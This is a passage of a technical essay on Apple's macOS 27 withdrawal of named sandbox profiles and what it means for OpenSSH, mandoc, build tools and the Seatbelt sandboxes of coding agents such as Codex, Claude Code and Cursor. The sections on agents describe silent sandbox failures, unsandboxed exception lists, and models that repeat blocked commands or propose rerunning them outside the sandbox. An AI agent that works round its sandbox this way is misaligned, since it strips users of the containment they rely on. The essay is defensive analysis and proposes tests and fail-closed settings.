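A more serious gap is that these reports are unlikely to reveal changes that weakened the sandbox's security. Every change attributed to Apple in the table blocked something a build needed, so users had a reason to complain. If Apple accidentally loosened a rule, the same builds would still succeed. The failure of Bazel's network blocking in 2019 is a rare report of a sandbox that allowed too much, and Bazel's developers never publicly established whether macOS had caused it.

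Bazel's test for blocked folders could catch such a fault because it tries to read something that the profile should block. An ordinary build that didn't read /var/log would have passed whether or not the block worked.

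## What Apple withdrew in macOS 27, and what that does to the argument from survival

Before June 2026, the only part of the interface known to have disappeared from macOS was sandbox-simplify, a command with few users. On 9 June, early in the macOS 27 beta period, Marius Schamschula wrote to OpenSSH's mailing list that version 10.3p1 no longer compiled with the Xcode 27 beta. On 14 August, Janiyan posted the compiler's output from a failed build of version 10.5p1. Apple had removed the constant kSBXProfilePureComputation from sandbox.h.

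OpenSSH's server, sshd, applies this profile, the strictest of the named ones, to the process that handles a connection before the user has logged in. Anyone who can reach the machine can send data to that process. If a bug let an attacker take it over, the sandbox should leave the attacker very little to work with. The call takes two lines in OpenSSH's macOS sandbox code, slightly shortened here:

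```
if (sandbox_init(kSBXProfilePureComputation, SANDBOX_NAMED, &errmsg) == -1)
    fatal("sandbox_init: %s", errmsg);
```

The compiler still recognized `sandbox_init` and printed only the old warning about its deprecation. It stopped at the profile's name.

Janiyan found Apple's explanation in the manual page for sandbox_init. Apple now writes there that the named profiles "must not be used when building against macOS SDK >= 27.0" and that processes opting into them "will be killed". The March 2017 version, Apple's *SANDBOX_INIT(3)*, only labels each profile DEPRECATED.

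The threat to kill programs rules out the workaround of declaring the missing constant by hand, as Nix's developers did with sandbox_init_with_parameters. A compiled program records which SDK it was built with, so macOS can identify a program built with the new SDK and stop it.

The same wording exempts programs built with older SDKs. If OpenSSH is compiled with the macOS 26 SDK, sshd should still be sandboxed on macOS 27, at least until Apple also removes the profiles from the system. Apple doesn't always make such an exception. In macOS 27 it also stopped asking users whether one developer's app may open another developer's data container, and now refuses access. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, thinks that change probably applies whichever SDK the developer used.

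### How the repair removed the sandbox

OpenSSH runs on many operating systems, so a script called `configure` examines the system before OpenSSH is compiled. The script builds small test programs, each using one function or constant, and notes which ones succeed. It then uses the results to choose a sandbox, such as seccomp on Linux.

Until August, `configure` selected the macOS sandbox if it found `sandbox.h` and `sandbox_init`. The macOS 27 beta still had both, so the script selected the sandbox and compilation failed on the missing constant. Janiyan got past the error by passing `--with-sandbox=no`, knowingly building an sshd without a sandbox.

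Darren Tucker, an OpenSSH developer, posted a patch the next day that made `configure` check for the constant too, and skip the macOS sandbox if it was missing. Tucker had tried the patch on an old Mac mini, where the sandbox still worked, but had no machine new enough to test it with the constant missing. Janiyan ran it on the macOS 27 beta, where `configure` found the function, the header and another libsandbox function, `sandbox_apply`, but not the constant. OpenSSH then compiled without Janiyan having to turn anything off.

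The patch fixed the build, but it also meant that OpenSSH could lose its sandbox without the user noticing. This kind of detection is sensible for most features, because people would rather have an incomplete program than none. But an sshd without a sandbox accepts logins just as before, so a user who updated Xcode and recompiled OpenSSH would have to read the output of `configure` to learn that the protection had gone.

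Users can still require the sandbox with `--with-sandbox=darwin`, but this helps only people who already suspect a problem. With that option, the patched script stops with an error if the constant is missing, much as Bazel does when a user names darwin-sandbox.

OpenSSH is much stricter once it is running. As the two lines of code show, sshd stops if sandbox_init returns an error. OpenSSH (2026) announced a similar rule for Linux in the notes for version 10.4, released in July: sshd now stops if it can't turn on seccomp, whereas before it logged the failure and carried on. The developers told people whose systems lack seccomp to disable the sandbox when they run `configure`. Under this policy, whoever compiles sshd decides whether it has a sandbox, and sshd then won't run if that sandbox fails to start. With the macOS 27 SDK, a script makes that decision by default, and the finished sshd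 contains no sandbox call that could fail.

According to the "Security" section of the OpenSSH 10.6 release notes, published on 6 October, sshd no longer supports sandboxing when built with SDK 27 or later, because Apple removed the interface with "no obvious alternative provided" (OpenSSH, 2026). On 5 November, *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reproduced the notes for the next release, which include a small correction to the Linux sandbox and nothing for macOS.

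These notes cover the source code that OpenSSH's developers publish. Apple compiles the sshd that comes with macOS and can give it any profile.

The loss came at a bad time, because a sandbox is most useful against bugs that attackers find before the developers have fixed them. In the 10.6 notes, OpenSSH's developers also say they have received a large number of security bug reports, many made with the help of AI models. Different people have found the same bugs independently, so the developers expect attackers to find them too.

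sandbox_init is still there, so "removed" slightly overstates what Apple did to the interface. OpenSSH might be able to pass it a short custom profile that denies everything by default, but OpenSSH would then depend on undocumented SBPL instead of a profile that Apple documented and later withdrew. Tucker and another OpenSSH developer, Damien Miller, asked on the list for Apple's developers to help find a replacement.

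OpenSSH's automated tests could not have given an early warning about macOS 27. On 17 August, Tucker had only just added macOS 26 to them, eleven months after Apple released it. He did so because GitHub, which hosts the test machines, had begun to offer it as a preview. A user who happened to compile OpenSSH with the macOS 27 beta reported the problem, and Janiyan posted the cause two months later.

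### Why mandoc deleted its sandbox

The withdrawal also affected mandoc, a program that formats manual pages. Since July 2016, mandoc had used the named profile that blocks internet connections, on systems that had it. Its configuration script had always tested the complete call, including the profile's name. Its developer, Ingo Schwarze, wrote in the same mailing-list thread that he therefore expected mandoc to compile unchanged on macOS 27, but without its sandbox, although he hadn't tried it.

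OpenSSH's developers had to write a patch to get that behaviour, whereas mandoc had it from the start. Schamschula noticed a problem with OpenSSH because its script checked too little, so the build failed when the compiler reached the missing constant. Mandoc's check was more careful, so its build would not have failed and there would have been no failure to report.

Schwarze decided to delete the sandbox code. He disliked having security code for one operating system that is disabled on that system, and users who saw it might get "a false sense of security". Deleting it doesn't change mandoc's protection when built with the new SDK, but anyone reading the source code can now see that there is no sandbox. However, people who compile new versions with an older SDK lose a sandbox that would probably still have worked.

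Apple itself has used mandoc as the standard formatter for manual pages on macOS since October 2022. Schwarze wrote that Apple had adopted a program with a sandbox made only for Apple's system and then deleted the interface it relied on, as far as he knew without ever contacting him. Apple may well warn Google before breaking Chrome, but Schwarze's experience is some evidence that small projects can't expect the same, even when Apple ships their software.

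### What remains in macOS 27

Apple released macOS 27 on 14 September 2026, and it still appears to include the sandbox-exec command. The best evidence is BX, a Mac app that starts coding agents and other programs with restricted access to files. According to *Mac-App BX*, an article on the German site ifun.de, the app uses sandbox-exec and supports macOS 26 and 27.

BX also shows that custom profiles still work. Its users choose which folders a program can change, only read, or not open at all, and no named profile could express those choices. BX must therefore give sandbox-exec its own profile with `-p` or `-f`. The article doesn't mention which, but the two options differ only in where sandbox-exec gets the profile text.

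The `-n` option is at greater risk because it relies on ready-made profiles. Apple compiles sandbox-exec, probably with the current SDK, so macOS might now kill it when somebody uses `-n`, though Apple could equally have exempted its own command. Running `sandbox-exec -n no-network /usr/bin/true` tests this, and should finish without printing anything if the profile still works. Scripts that use `-n` can switch to a short custom profile. For example, `(version 1) (allow default) (deny network*)` is roughly equivalent to `no-network`.

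| Part | Evidence about macOS 27 | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| sandbox-exec | BX uses it and supports macOS 27 | Present |
| `-p` and `-f` | BX needs custom profiles | Working |
| `-n` | Listed in the older manual page | Unknown, and doubtful |
| Named profiles in C programs | Missing from the header; Apple says it will kill programs that opt in | Withdrawn for programs built with SDK 27 or later |
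| sandbox_init | The beta header declares it | Present |
| sandbox_init with custom text | Apple's ban covers only the named profiles | Probably working |
| sandbox_init_with_parameters | Current versions of Nix need it for every build | Probably working |
| sandbox_apply | Present in the beta, according to OpenSSH's `configure` | Present |

The evidence for the C functions is less direct. A script like `configure` shows only that a program can refer to a function, which is also true of the AGL graphics functions that now do nothing. The evidence for `sandbox_init_with_parameters` is better, because users would very likely have noticed if it had failed. If libsandbox had stopped accepting even Nix's minimal profile, nobody could build anything with Nix on macOS 27.

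Apple withdrew the only use of sandbox_init that it had documented, while custom profiles, which it has refused to support for years, still work. Its documentation is therefore a poor guide to which parts will last. Apple hasn't given a reason for the withdrawal, but it more plausibly considered which software depends on each part. WebKit, Chromium and Apple's own build tools all write their own profiles, while the only programs known to be affected by the withdrawal are OpenSSH and mandoc.

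Later updates don't seem to have reversed the withdrawal of the named profiles. MacRumors' *Apple Announces macOS 27 Golden Gate With New Siri* (2026) dates version 27.2, the first major update, to 26 October. Apple softened one change in that update, so upgrading to macOS 27 no longer removes Rosetta, but OpenSSH's notes from ten days later don't mention restoring a sandbox. Version 27.3 was still in beta testing in November.

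### Where Apple announced the change

People who read only Apple's release notes for ordinary users could easily have missed the withdrawal. Those notes, which iClarified's *macOS 27 Golden Gate Release Notes* (2026) reprinted in full, describe new features in Siri, Safari and Shortcuts but don't mention sandbox profiles.

Apple also publishes notes for developers, which its index page, *macOS Release Notes*, describes as covering API changes and deprecations. Apple announced the end of AGL in these notes. The Eclectic Light Company's 25 June summary of the removals in the macOS 27 notes listed an old DVD framework and a disk format but no sandbox profiles, although OpenSSH had been failing to compile for more than two weeks by then. The summary covered only the changes its writer knew about, and Apple kept revising the notes through the summer, so the writer may have overlooked a mention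 or Apple may have added one later.

The notice that OpenSSH's developers cited was in the manual page for sandbox_init. Developers have little reason to reread the manual for a function their program has called for ten years. More people saw the compiler error, but only if their scripts let the compiler run far enough to produce it.

### What ten releases of survival are worth

Developers who rely on the sandbox often point out how long it has lasted. The *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report*, written for Gas Town, a project that runs teams of coding agents, concluded on 8 March 2026 that sandbox-exec "won't go away soon" because Apple's own services depend on the mechanism in the kernel. That was three months before the first report about OpenSSH. A comment in the source code of nono, another sandboxing tool, describes the functions it calls as private but "stable for years". A similar comment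 in Octomind, an agent tool, calls sandbox_init stable across all versions of macOS.

These statements are all accurate about the past. Gas Town's researchers tested the command on macOS 15, and sandbox_init with a custom profile probably still works on macOS 27. But the named profiles also worked until Apple withdrew them in June 2026.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a record of survival is worth. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, assumes that each release has the same unknown chance, p, of removing the feature. Before any evidence, it treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A feature with a high p would probably have gone early, so each release it survives makes the high values less credible. After n releases without a removal, the average of the remaining possibilities is

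```
∫ p(1−p)ⁿ dp  ÷  ∫ (1−p)ⁿ dp  =  1/(n+2)
```

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The result is the chance that the next release removes the feature.

After Apple deprecated sandbox_init in macOS 10.8, the named profiles survived 13 yearly releases, from 10.9 to 26. Apple withdrew them in the next release, macOS 27. The rule would have put the chance of that at 1/15, or 6.7%.

If sandbox-exec is present in macOS 27, as BX indicates, it has survived 10 releases since 10.12, the earliest version in which anyone has reported its deprecation notice. Its chance of disappearing from macOS 28 would be 1/12, or 8.3%. To survive three more releases it would have to get through each in turn, with slightly better odds every time:

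```
11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 = 11/14
```

That is a 79% chance of survival, so the chance of removal by macOS 30 is 21%.

On this measure, the named profiles had the better record of the two just before Apple withdrew them. That doesn't disprove the rule. Events with a 6.7% chance do happen, and this case attracted attention because it happened. But it does correct the belief that ten years of survival make removal almost impossible. Even a formula that counts every year in the feature's favour leaves about a one in five risk of removal over three years.

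The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, partly because they depend on where the count begins. If it begins in March 2017, the date of the first known manual page that labels the profiles themselves as deprecated, the profiles survived only nine releases, and the rule gives 9.1% instead of 6.7%. The rule's starting assumption is also crude. For a feature that Apple has just deprecated, n is zero, and the rule gives a 50% chance of removal in the next release, far more than Apple's usual pace would justify.

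A deeper problem is that the formula assumes repeated trials of the same experiment, and macOS releases aren't that. Apple's reasons for keeping something one year usually still apply the next, so ten releases may reflect only one or two decisions. When those reasons change, the earlier releases become much weaker evidence of what Apple will keep.

In October 2026 Apple said it would revise the Mac's security settings, after some developers had used a permission called Full Disk Access in ways that could expose everything on a user's computer. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that Apple expects more capable AI agents to increase the danger. In the second beta of macOS 27.3, Apple split a broad permission for controlling the Mac into two narrower ones. Users can, for example, let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, according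 to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Apps that already have broad access keep it.

These changes concern permissions that users give to apps, and neither report mentions sandbox-exec. Apple's new concern might lead it to replace sandbox-exec, because so many agents now use this undocumented security tool, or to keep it, because it restricts those agents. The years from 2016 to 2025 provide almost no evidence of which is more likely, because coding agents hardly existed for most of that time.

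The formula also ignores what Apple would break by removing something, so it treats a constant used by OpenSSH the same as a command used by Xcode. Apple's dependence on sandbox-exec is a good reason to put the risk of removal in macOS 28 below 8.3%, though nobody outside Apple can calculate how far below. The formula also counts only removals, so a release in which a profile rule stopped working without an error would count as another year of survival.

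Apple would also find it hard to withdraw sandbox-exec the way it withdrew the named profiles. It was able to limit that change to newly built programs because each program calls sandbox_init itself and records its own SDK version. When Bazel or an old copy of Swift runs sandbox-exec, Apple's program is the one that calls libsandbox, so the age of the tool that started it makes no difference. Apple could keep the command for a few years and print warnings, or add a check for older tools. If it deleted the file, every tool that runs sandbox-exec would be affected as soon as its user upgraded macOS.

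## What carries over to coding agents, and what does not

Deleting sandbox-exec would affect at least two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor, because both start commands through it. Anthropic's Claude Code relies on the same kernel sandbox. The history of Bazel and Nix is a fair guide to how such a sandbox breaks, but it is less useful for judging how serious a break would be, because agents run a much wider range of programs, often without anyone checking the command first.

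### How the agents apply the sandbox

Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix a failing test in /Users/ana/project. The model writes shell commands to search her code, install a missing package and run the tests. The agent runs each command in its own sandboxed process.

Codex writes a profile in memory and passes it to `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -p`, as Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026). The profile starts with `(deny default)`, then permits reading any file and writing in the project folder. Codex's default mode also blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The project's `.git` and `.codex` folders stay read-only.

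A description of Codex's central component, *codex-core*, lists /usr/bin/sandbox-exec as a dependency on macOS. Without it, a command that Codex runs through sandbox-exec couldn't start. What Codex would do next is less clear. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when the sandbox blocks a command, Codex can ask the user to approve another attempt with wider permissions. But a missing launcher isn't a blocked operation, so Codex might just report the error.

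Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on. Anthropic writes in its documentation that the sandbox uses Seatbelt on Macs, but doesn't specify whether it does so through the command or the library. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk but write only to the project and a temporary folder. They reach the internet through a proxy, a program on the same machine that checks each address against a list of permitted sites. The sandbox covers only shell commands, and Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

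If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true. At present this mainly affects Linux, where users have to install extra packages. If Claude Code depends on sandbox-exec and Apple removed it, the result would depend on whether Claude Code checks for sandbox-exec at startup. If it does, it would run all commands without a sandbox by default. Otherwise each sandboxed command would probably fail.

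In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code shows a warning before running commands unprotected. The October version of the documentation doesn't mention the warning, but this may only be a change of wording. On 29 May, Anthropic (2026) removed a separate startup notice that commands would run in the sandbox. Users can still check whether the sandbox is on with /status, but they can no longer infer from a missing notice that it is off.

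Cursor's engineers considered four methods and chose Seatbelt, according to Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026). The App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trust. Containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

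Hearn had pointed out to simonw on Hacker News that Apple has to keep entitlements working as the internals of macOS change. The engineers gave up that advantage, and Cursor instead generates a profile from the project and organization settings and a .cursorignore file, which lists what the agent may not read. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, commands can write to the open project and /tmp but can't use the network.

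Zed, another code editor, has sandboxed its agent's terminal by default since version 1.14. Zed and nono call sandbox_init directly, so removing only the sandbox-exec command wouldn't affect them. Like Nix's, their sandboxing would break if libsandbox stopped accepting custom profiles.

| Agent | Route to the sandbox | Files a command can change | Network | If the sandbox can't start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
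| Codex | sandbox-exec | Approved folders, except .git and .codex | Off by default | The command can't start; the next step is unclear |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt; command or library not specified | The project and a temporary folder, with exceptions | Through a proxy | Commands run unsandboxed, unless the user has forbidden it |
| Cursor | sandbox-exec | The project and /tmp, with exceptions | Off by default | Not covered in Haugland's account |

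### What a silent change would cost

If Bazel's write rules stopped working, a faulty script might leave a file in the wrong folder, and Ana's build might succeed only on her Mac. Her team could lose days to this, but they could correct the build description and rebuild.

An agent uses the sandbox to limit harm, not to make builds repeatable. If the sandbox stopped enforcing its write rules, a mistaken command could overwrite Ana's notes or another project while she believed they were protected, and rebuilding wouldn't recover them.

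She might also have stopped checking commands. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without asking, because the sandbox is supposed to contain them. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Fewer interruptions are the main attraction of the feature, since people who approve commands all day stop reading them carefully. But if a rule weakened, the user would lose the kernel's protection after already giving up the manual check.

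Network rules also matter more for an agent. All three agents let commands read most of the disk by default, which can include passwords and keys, and rely on network restrictions to stop commands from sending them anywhere. If those restrictions failed, as Bazel's network blocking did in 2019, everything the agent can read could be exposed.

A sandbox failure could also come from software other than Apple's. An early version of sandbox-runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on, didn't enforce its network limits under one configuration, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*.

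### Denials inside permitted folders

Codex's deny-default profile resembles Nix's more than Bazel's, so a change by Apple is more likely to cause a visible failure than to accidentally loosen the sandbox. But agents also have to protect some files inside writable folders, so within those folders their profiles allow writes except to the files they list.

Cursor's published rules, for example, deny changes to .vscode folders, most of the .cursor folder, and the settings and hooks in .git. Other programs load these files as settings or run them as scripts. Claude Code protects a similar list. Each of these rules is an exception to a broader permission, so if macOS stopped matching a rule's path, as happened to Bazel's rule on Big Sur, changes to the protected file would succeed and the user would see no error.

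The agents' developers have dealt with links like the one that defeated Bazel's block on `/var/log`. One of Cursor's rules treats `/private` as optional, so it matches both spellings of such a path. On macOS, Claude Code also blocks the real location when a blocked path passes through a link. These measures cover links that the developers know how to resolve, but the developers couldn't have anticipated Big Sur's new way of shortening paths.

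These profiles name only a few folders, as Bazel's does, so they are unlikely to reach the size limits that Nix ran into.

### A wider range of programs

A project built with Bazel or Nix runs largely the same compilers and scripts every day. A coding agent might run any program on the user's Mac, including one installed an hour ago, so nobody can list in advance everything the sandbox must permit.

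Besides files, programs often need to read system values (sysctls) from the kernel, such as the number of processor cores. A deny-default profile has to permit these too. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer found that the Mojo compiler crashed because Codex's profile didn't let it read the sizes of two processor caches. The crash appeared inside Mojo's crash reporter, so the developer first asked how to turn the reporter off.

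Cursor user max_at_opentrons described a similar problem in *Numpy segfaults when imported in an agent sandbox*, reporting that loading NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, crashed Python on macOS 26.3. The user suspected that NumPy was requesting the number of physical processor cores. Neither program needed that information for anything dangerous, but apparently neither had ever had to handle being denied it.

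Other failures come from the way an agent controls the network. Anthropic's documentation warns that Go programs such as GitHub's command-line tool may fail to verify secure connections under Seatbelt, and that git can't connect over SSH from inside the sandbox on a Mac, even to a permitted site. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists failures under Claude Code that look like unrelated bugs, including an error that a server's address is already in use.

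For several of these programs, Anthropic suggests adding the command to a list of commands that run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. That is a sensible way to use Docker, but each incompatibility can then permanently reduce what the sandbox covers. If an Apple update made another common tool fail, some users would presumably add it to the same list.

Agents also differ from build tools in who handles the error first. Bazel stops and a developer investigates, whereas in an agent the model receives the error and generates the next step. Haugland describes models that kept repeating the same blocked command without requesting different permissions. Cursor's engineers changed the output to name the restriction that blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend asking the user for wider access. Claude Code may likewise propose rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox.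 A macOS change that blocks harmless operations can therefore lead to more requests to leave the sandbox, which users may approve without much thought.

### zsh on macOS 26

In May 2026, a Cursor user running macOS 26.5 reported that every sandboxed command failed with exit code 1 and no output. The agent was running its commands through zsh, the standard Mac shell. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, the user reproduced the symptom outside Cursor with a profile equivalent to this:

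```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec)
(allow file-read*)
```

If these lines are in bare.sb, `sandbox-exec -f bare.sb /bin/bash -c 'echo hello'` prints `hello`, but the same command with `/bin/zsh` prints nothing. The user explained that zsh 5.9 reads several hardware values as it starts, including `hw.targettype` and `hw.osenvironment`. The profile doesn't allow zsh to read any system values, so the kernel blocks the reads and zsh exits.

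Cursor's staff confirmed this on the same version of macOS. But zsh worked when they ran it in Cursor's actual sandbox, because Cursor's profile permits more system values than the bare one. They suspected that something else had caused the user's failure, perhaps a zsh plugin or a different blocked operation, and asked for logs. By then the problem had disappeared. The user said this had happened once before, and nobody established the cause.

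The thread shows that zsh on macOS 26.5 can't start under a bare deny-default profile, but not that Apple broke Cursor. The user believed the same setup worked on macOS 15, though nobody in the thread compared the two versions. A change by Apple is plausible because zsh 5.9 was released in 2022, so any new requests it makes probably come from Apple's build or from a system library it loads, much as many programs on Big Sur began opening an extra version file.

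The user thought Claude Code had the same fault and linked to issue 49820 in its bug tracker. The thread doesn't include an outcome for that issue. The link alone isn't enough to show that Claude Code's actual profile failed, since the user's explanation turned out not to fit Cursor's profile. Anthropic has fixed a different zsh problem, in which the macOS sandbox caused an error message for every background job, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*.

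The continued availability of sandbox-exec did not prevent this problem. The command was present and accepted the profile, and macOS enforced the rules as written. The `(deny default)` rule is meant to refuse system values that the profile doesn't list. An outside developer relying on the bare profile would have had to discover the new requirement even if Apple had never changed the sandbox.

An exit code with no message is also easy to misread. The search tool grep exits with code 1 and prints nothing when it finds no match. If zsh failed while an agent was searching Ana's code for a function, the failure could look like an empty search result, and the agent could write a second copy of a function that already exists.

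Cursor's staff suggested that the user turn off the sandbox to keep working while they investigated. *In the Cursor IDE and CLI, when the agent tries to run* includes a reply about what looked like a "known macOS sandbox issue", which recommended a mode that disables the sandbox and asks for approval of every command. That mode keeps some protection, at least while the user reads the requests. But both workarounds stay in place after the fault is fixed unless the user reverses them, so a brief and obvious failure can leave someone without a sandbox for months.

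### The agents inside Xcode

Apple has offered Codex and Claude Agent, which runs Claude Code, inside Xcode since version 26.3. If Xcode restricts them with custom profiles, Apple is using the same unsupported method that other companies use for agents. The available evidence doesn't show whether it does.

Most of the evidence here comes from *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum about sign-in errors. Users there found that Xcode downloads its own copy of Claude Code and checks that Anthropic signed it. When one user replaced that copy with one for Intel Macs, Xcode reported that the agent either had the wrong signature or had "violated sandboxing rules".

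The wording suggests that Xcode has some sandboxing rules for agents, which could be entitlements, a custom profile or something else. The message is weak evidence of such rules, because the user later concluded that the actual problem was that Xcode had downloaded a program for Apple's chips, which couldn't run on an Intel Mac.

A custom profile would make Apple less likely to remove the interface in the next release, because Apple would have one more product to change first. Apple could still update Xcode and macOS together, as it could for Xcode's build scripts. A custom profile would also make Claude Code's own sandbox fail inside Xcode's, since a sandboxed process can't apply a second sandbox. The user would then depend on the rules Apple had chosen.

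If Xcode uses the App Sandbox instead, Apple can run at least two agents under its supported sandboxing system. Cursor might not be able to do the same, because Apple controls both Xcode and the operating system. If Xcode doesn't sandbox the agents at all, anyone using Claude Agent there would need Claude Code's own sandbox, which is off by default in the ordinary version.

### Precautions the record supports

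The past faults suggest a short set of tests to run on each macOS beta, including betas of minor updates. Half of the tests should succeed and half should fail.

| Operation inside the sandbox | Expected result | Past fault of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Print a word from zsh, then from bash | Both print it | zsh under a bare profile on macOS 26 |
| Load NumPy and compile a small program | Both finish | NumPy in Cursor, Mojo in Codex |
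| Create a file in a project kept outside /Users | The file exists | Bazel's path on Big Sur |
| Create a file in the home folder | An error, and no file | No confirmed case from a macOS update |
| Change a protected file in the project | An error, and the file is unchanged | Bazel's ineffective block on /var/log |
| Connect to a server that is not permitted | An error, and the server receives nothing | Bazel's network blocking in 2019 |

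These tests need to go through the agent's real launcher and profile, because in the zsh thread a profile typed by hand failed where Cursor's worked. Anthropic gives Claude Code users a similar set of checks and tells them to have Claude run the commands. Commands that a user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they wouldn't test it.

The last three tests also need a control. If the test server is down, the connection fails whether or not the sandbox works, so the tester should first confirm that the same operation succeeds without the sandbox. Afterwards, the tester should check whether the file exists instead of trusting the exit code, because WebKit's build scripts reported success after the sandbox had blocked them.

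The choice of folder can also make a test uninformative. Bolin's *fix*, a change to Codex's source code, corrected an optional zsh mode that ran commands without the sandbox. The change includes a test that attempts a write to a folder in /tmp, which the sandbox should block. Codex can treat /tmp as writable, so the test first has to remove it from the permitted folders. Otherwise, the write could succeed whether or not the sandbox was working.

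Developers who test a macOS beta can warn their users before the final release, but people also run old versions of an agent on new versions of macOS. To protect these users, the agent could try one forbidden write and one forbidden connection when it starts. This wouldn't find every weakened rule, but it would catch a profile that no longer applied at all, which is when automatic approval is most dangerous.

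When the sandbox fails to apply, an agent that normally runs commands automatically should refuse to run them. Nix does this when its call to libsandbox fails, whereas Bazel by default falls back to a weaker method. Claude Code users can get the stricter behavior by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which also prevents Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. Neither setting would detect a sandbox that starts normally but enforces less than it should.

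The drawback of refusing to run is that if Apple removed sandbox-exec, everyone with the strict settings would have to wait for an update before using an agent that depended on it. If someone is at the keyboard, the agent can reasonably ask them to approve every command for a few days instead. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it should stop. Either way, this decision should not be made in the agent's build scripts, which is where OpenSSH made it.

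Toolmakers can also make future repairs easier by keeping the profile separate from the code that applies it. Codex already stores its basic rules and network rules in two SBPL files, apart from the code that builds the final profile. If macOS 28 required another system value, OpenAI could add it to those files without changing the launcher. If Apple removed only the sandbox-exec command, OpenAI could keep the rules and call libsandbox instead, as Nix's developers did in 2024.

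If Apple stopped accepting custom profiles, the SBPL files would be useless, but Codex's developers wouldn't have to recover their access decisions from the old profile. Codex decides which folders a command may change and whether it may use the network before translating those decisions into rules for macOS, Linux or Windows. The developers would still need another way to enforce the decisions on a Mac, perhaps with a virtual machine.
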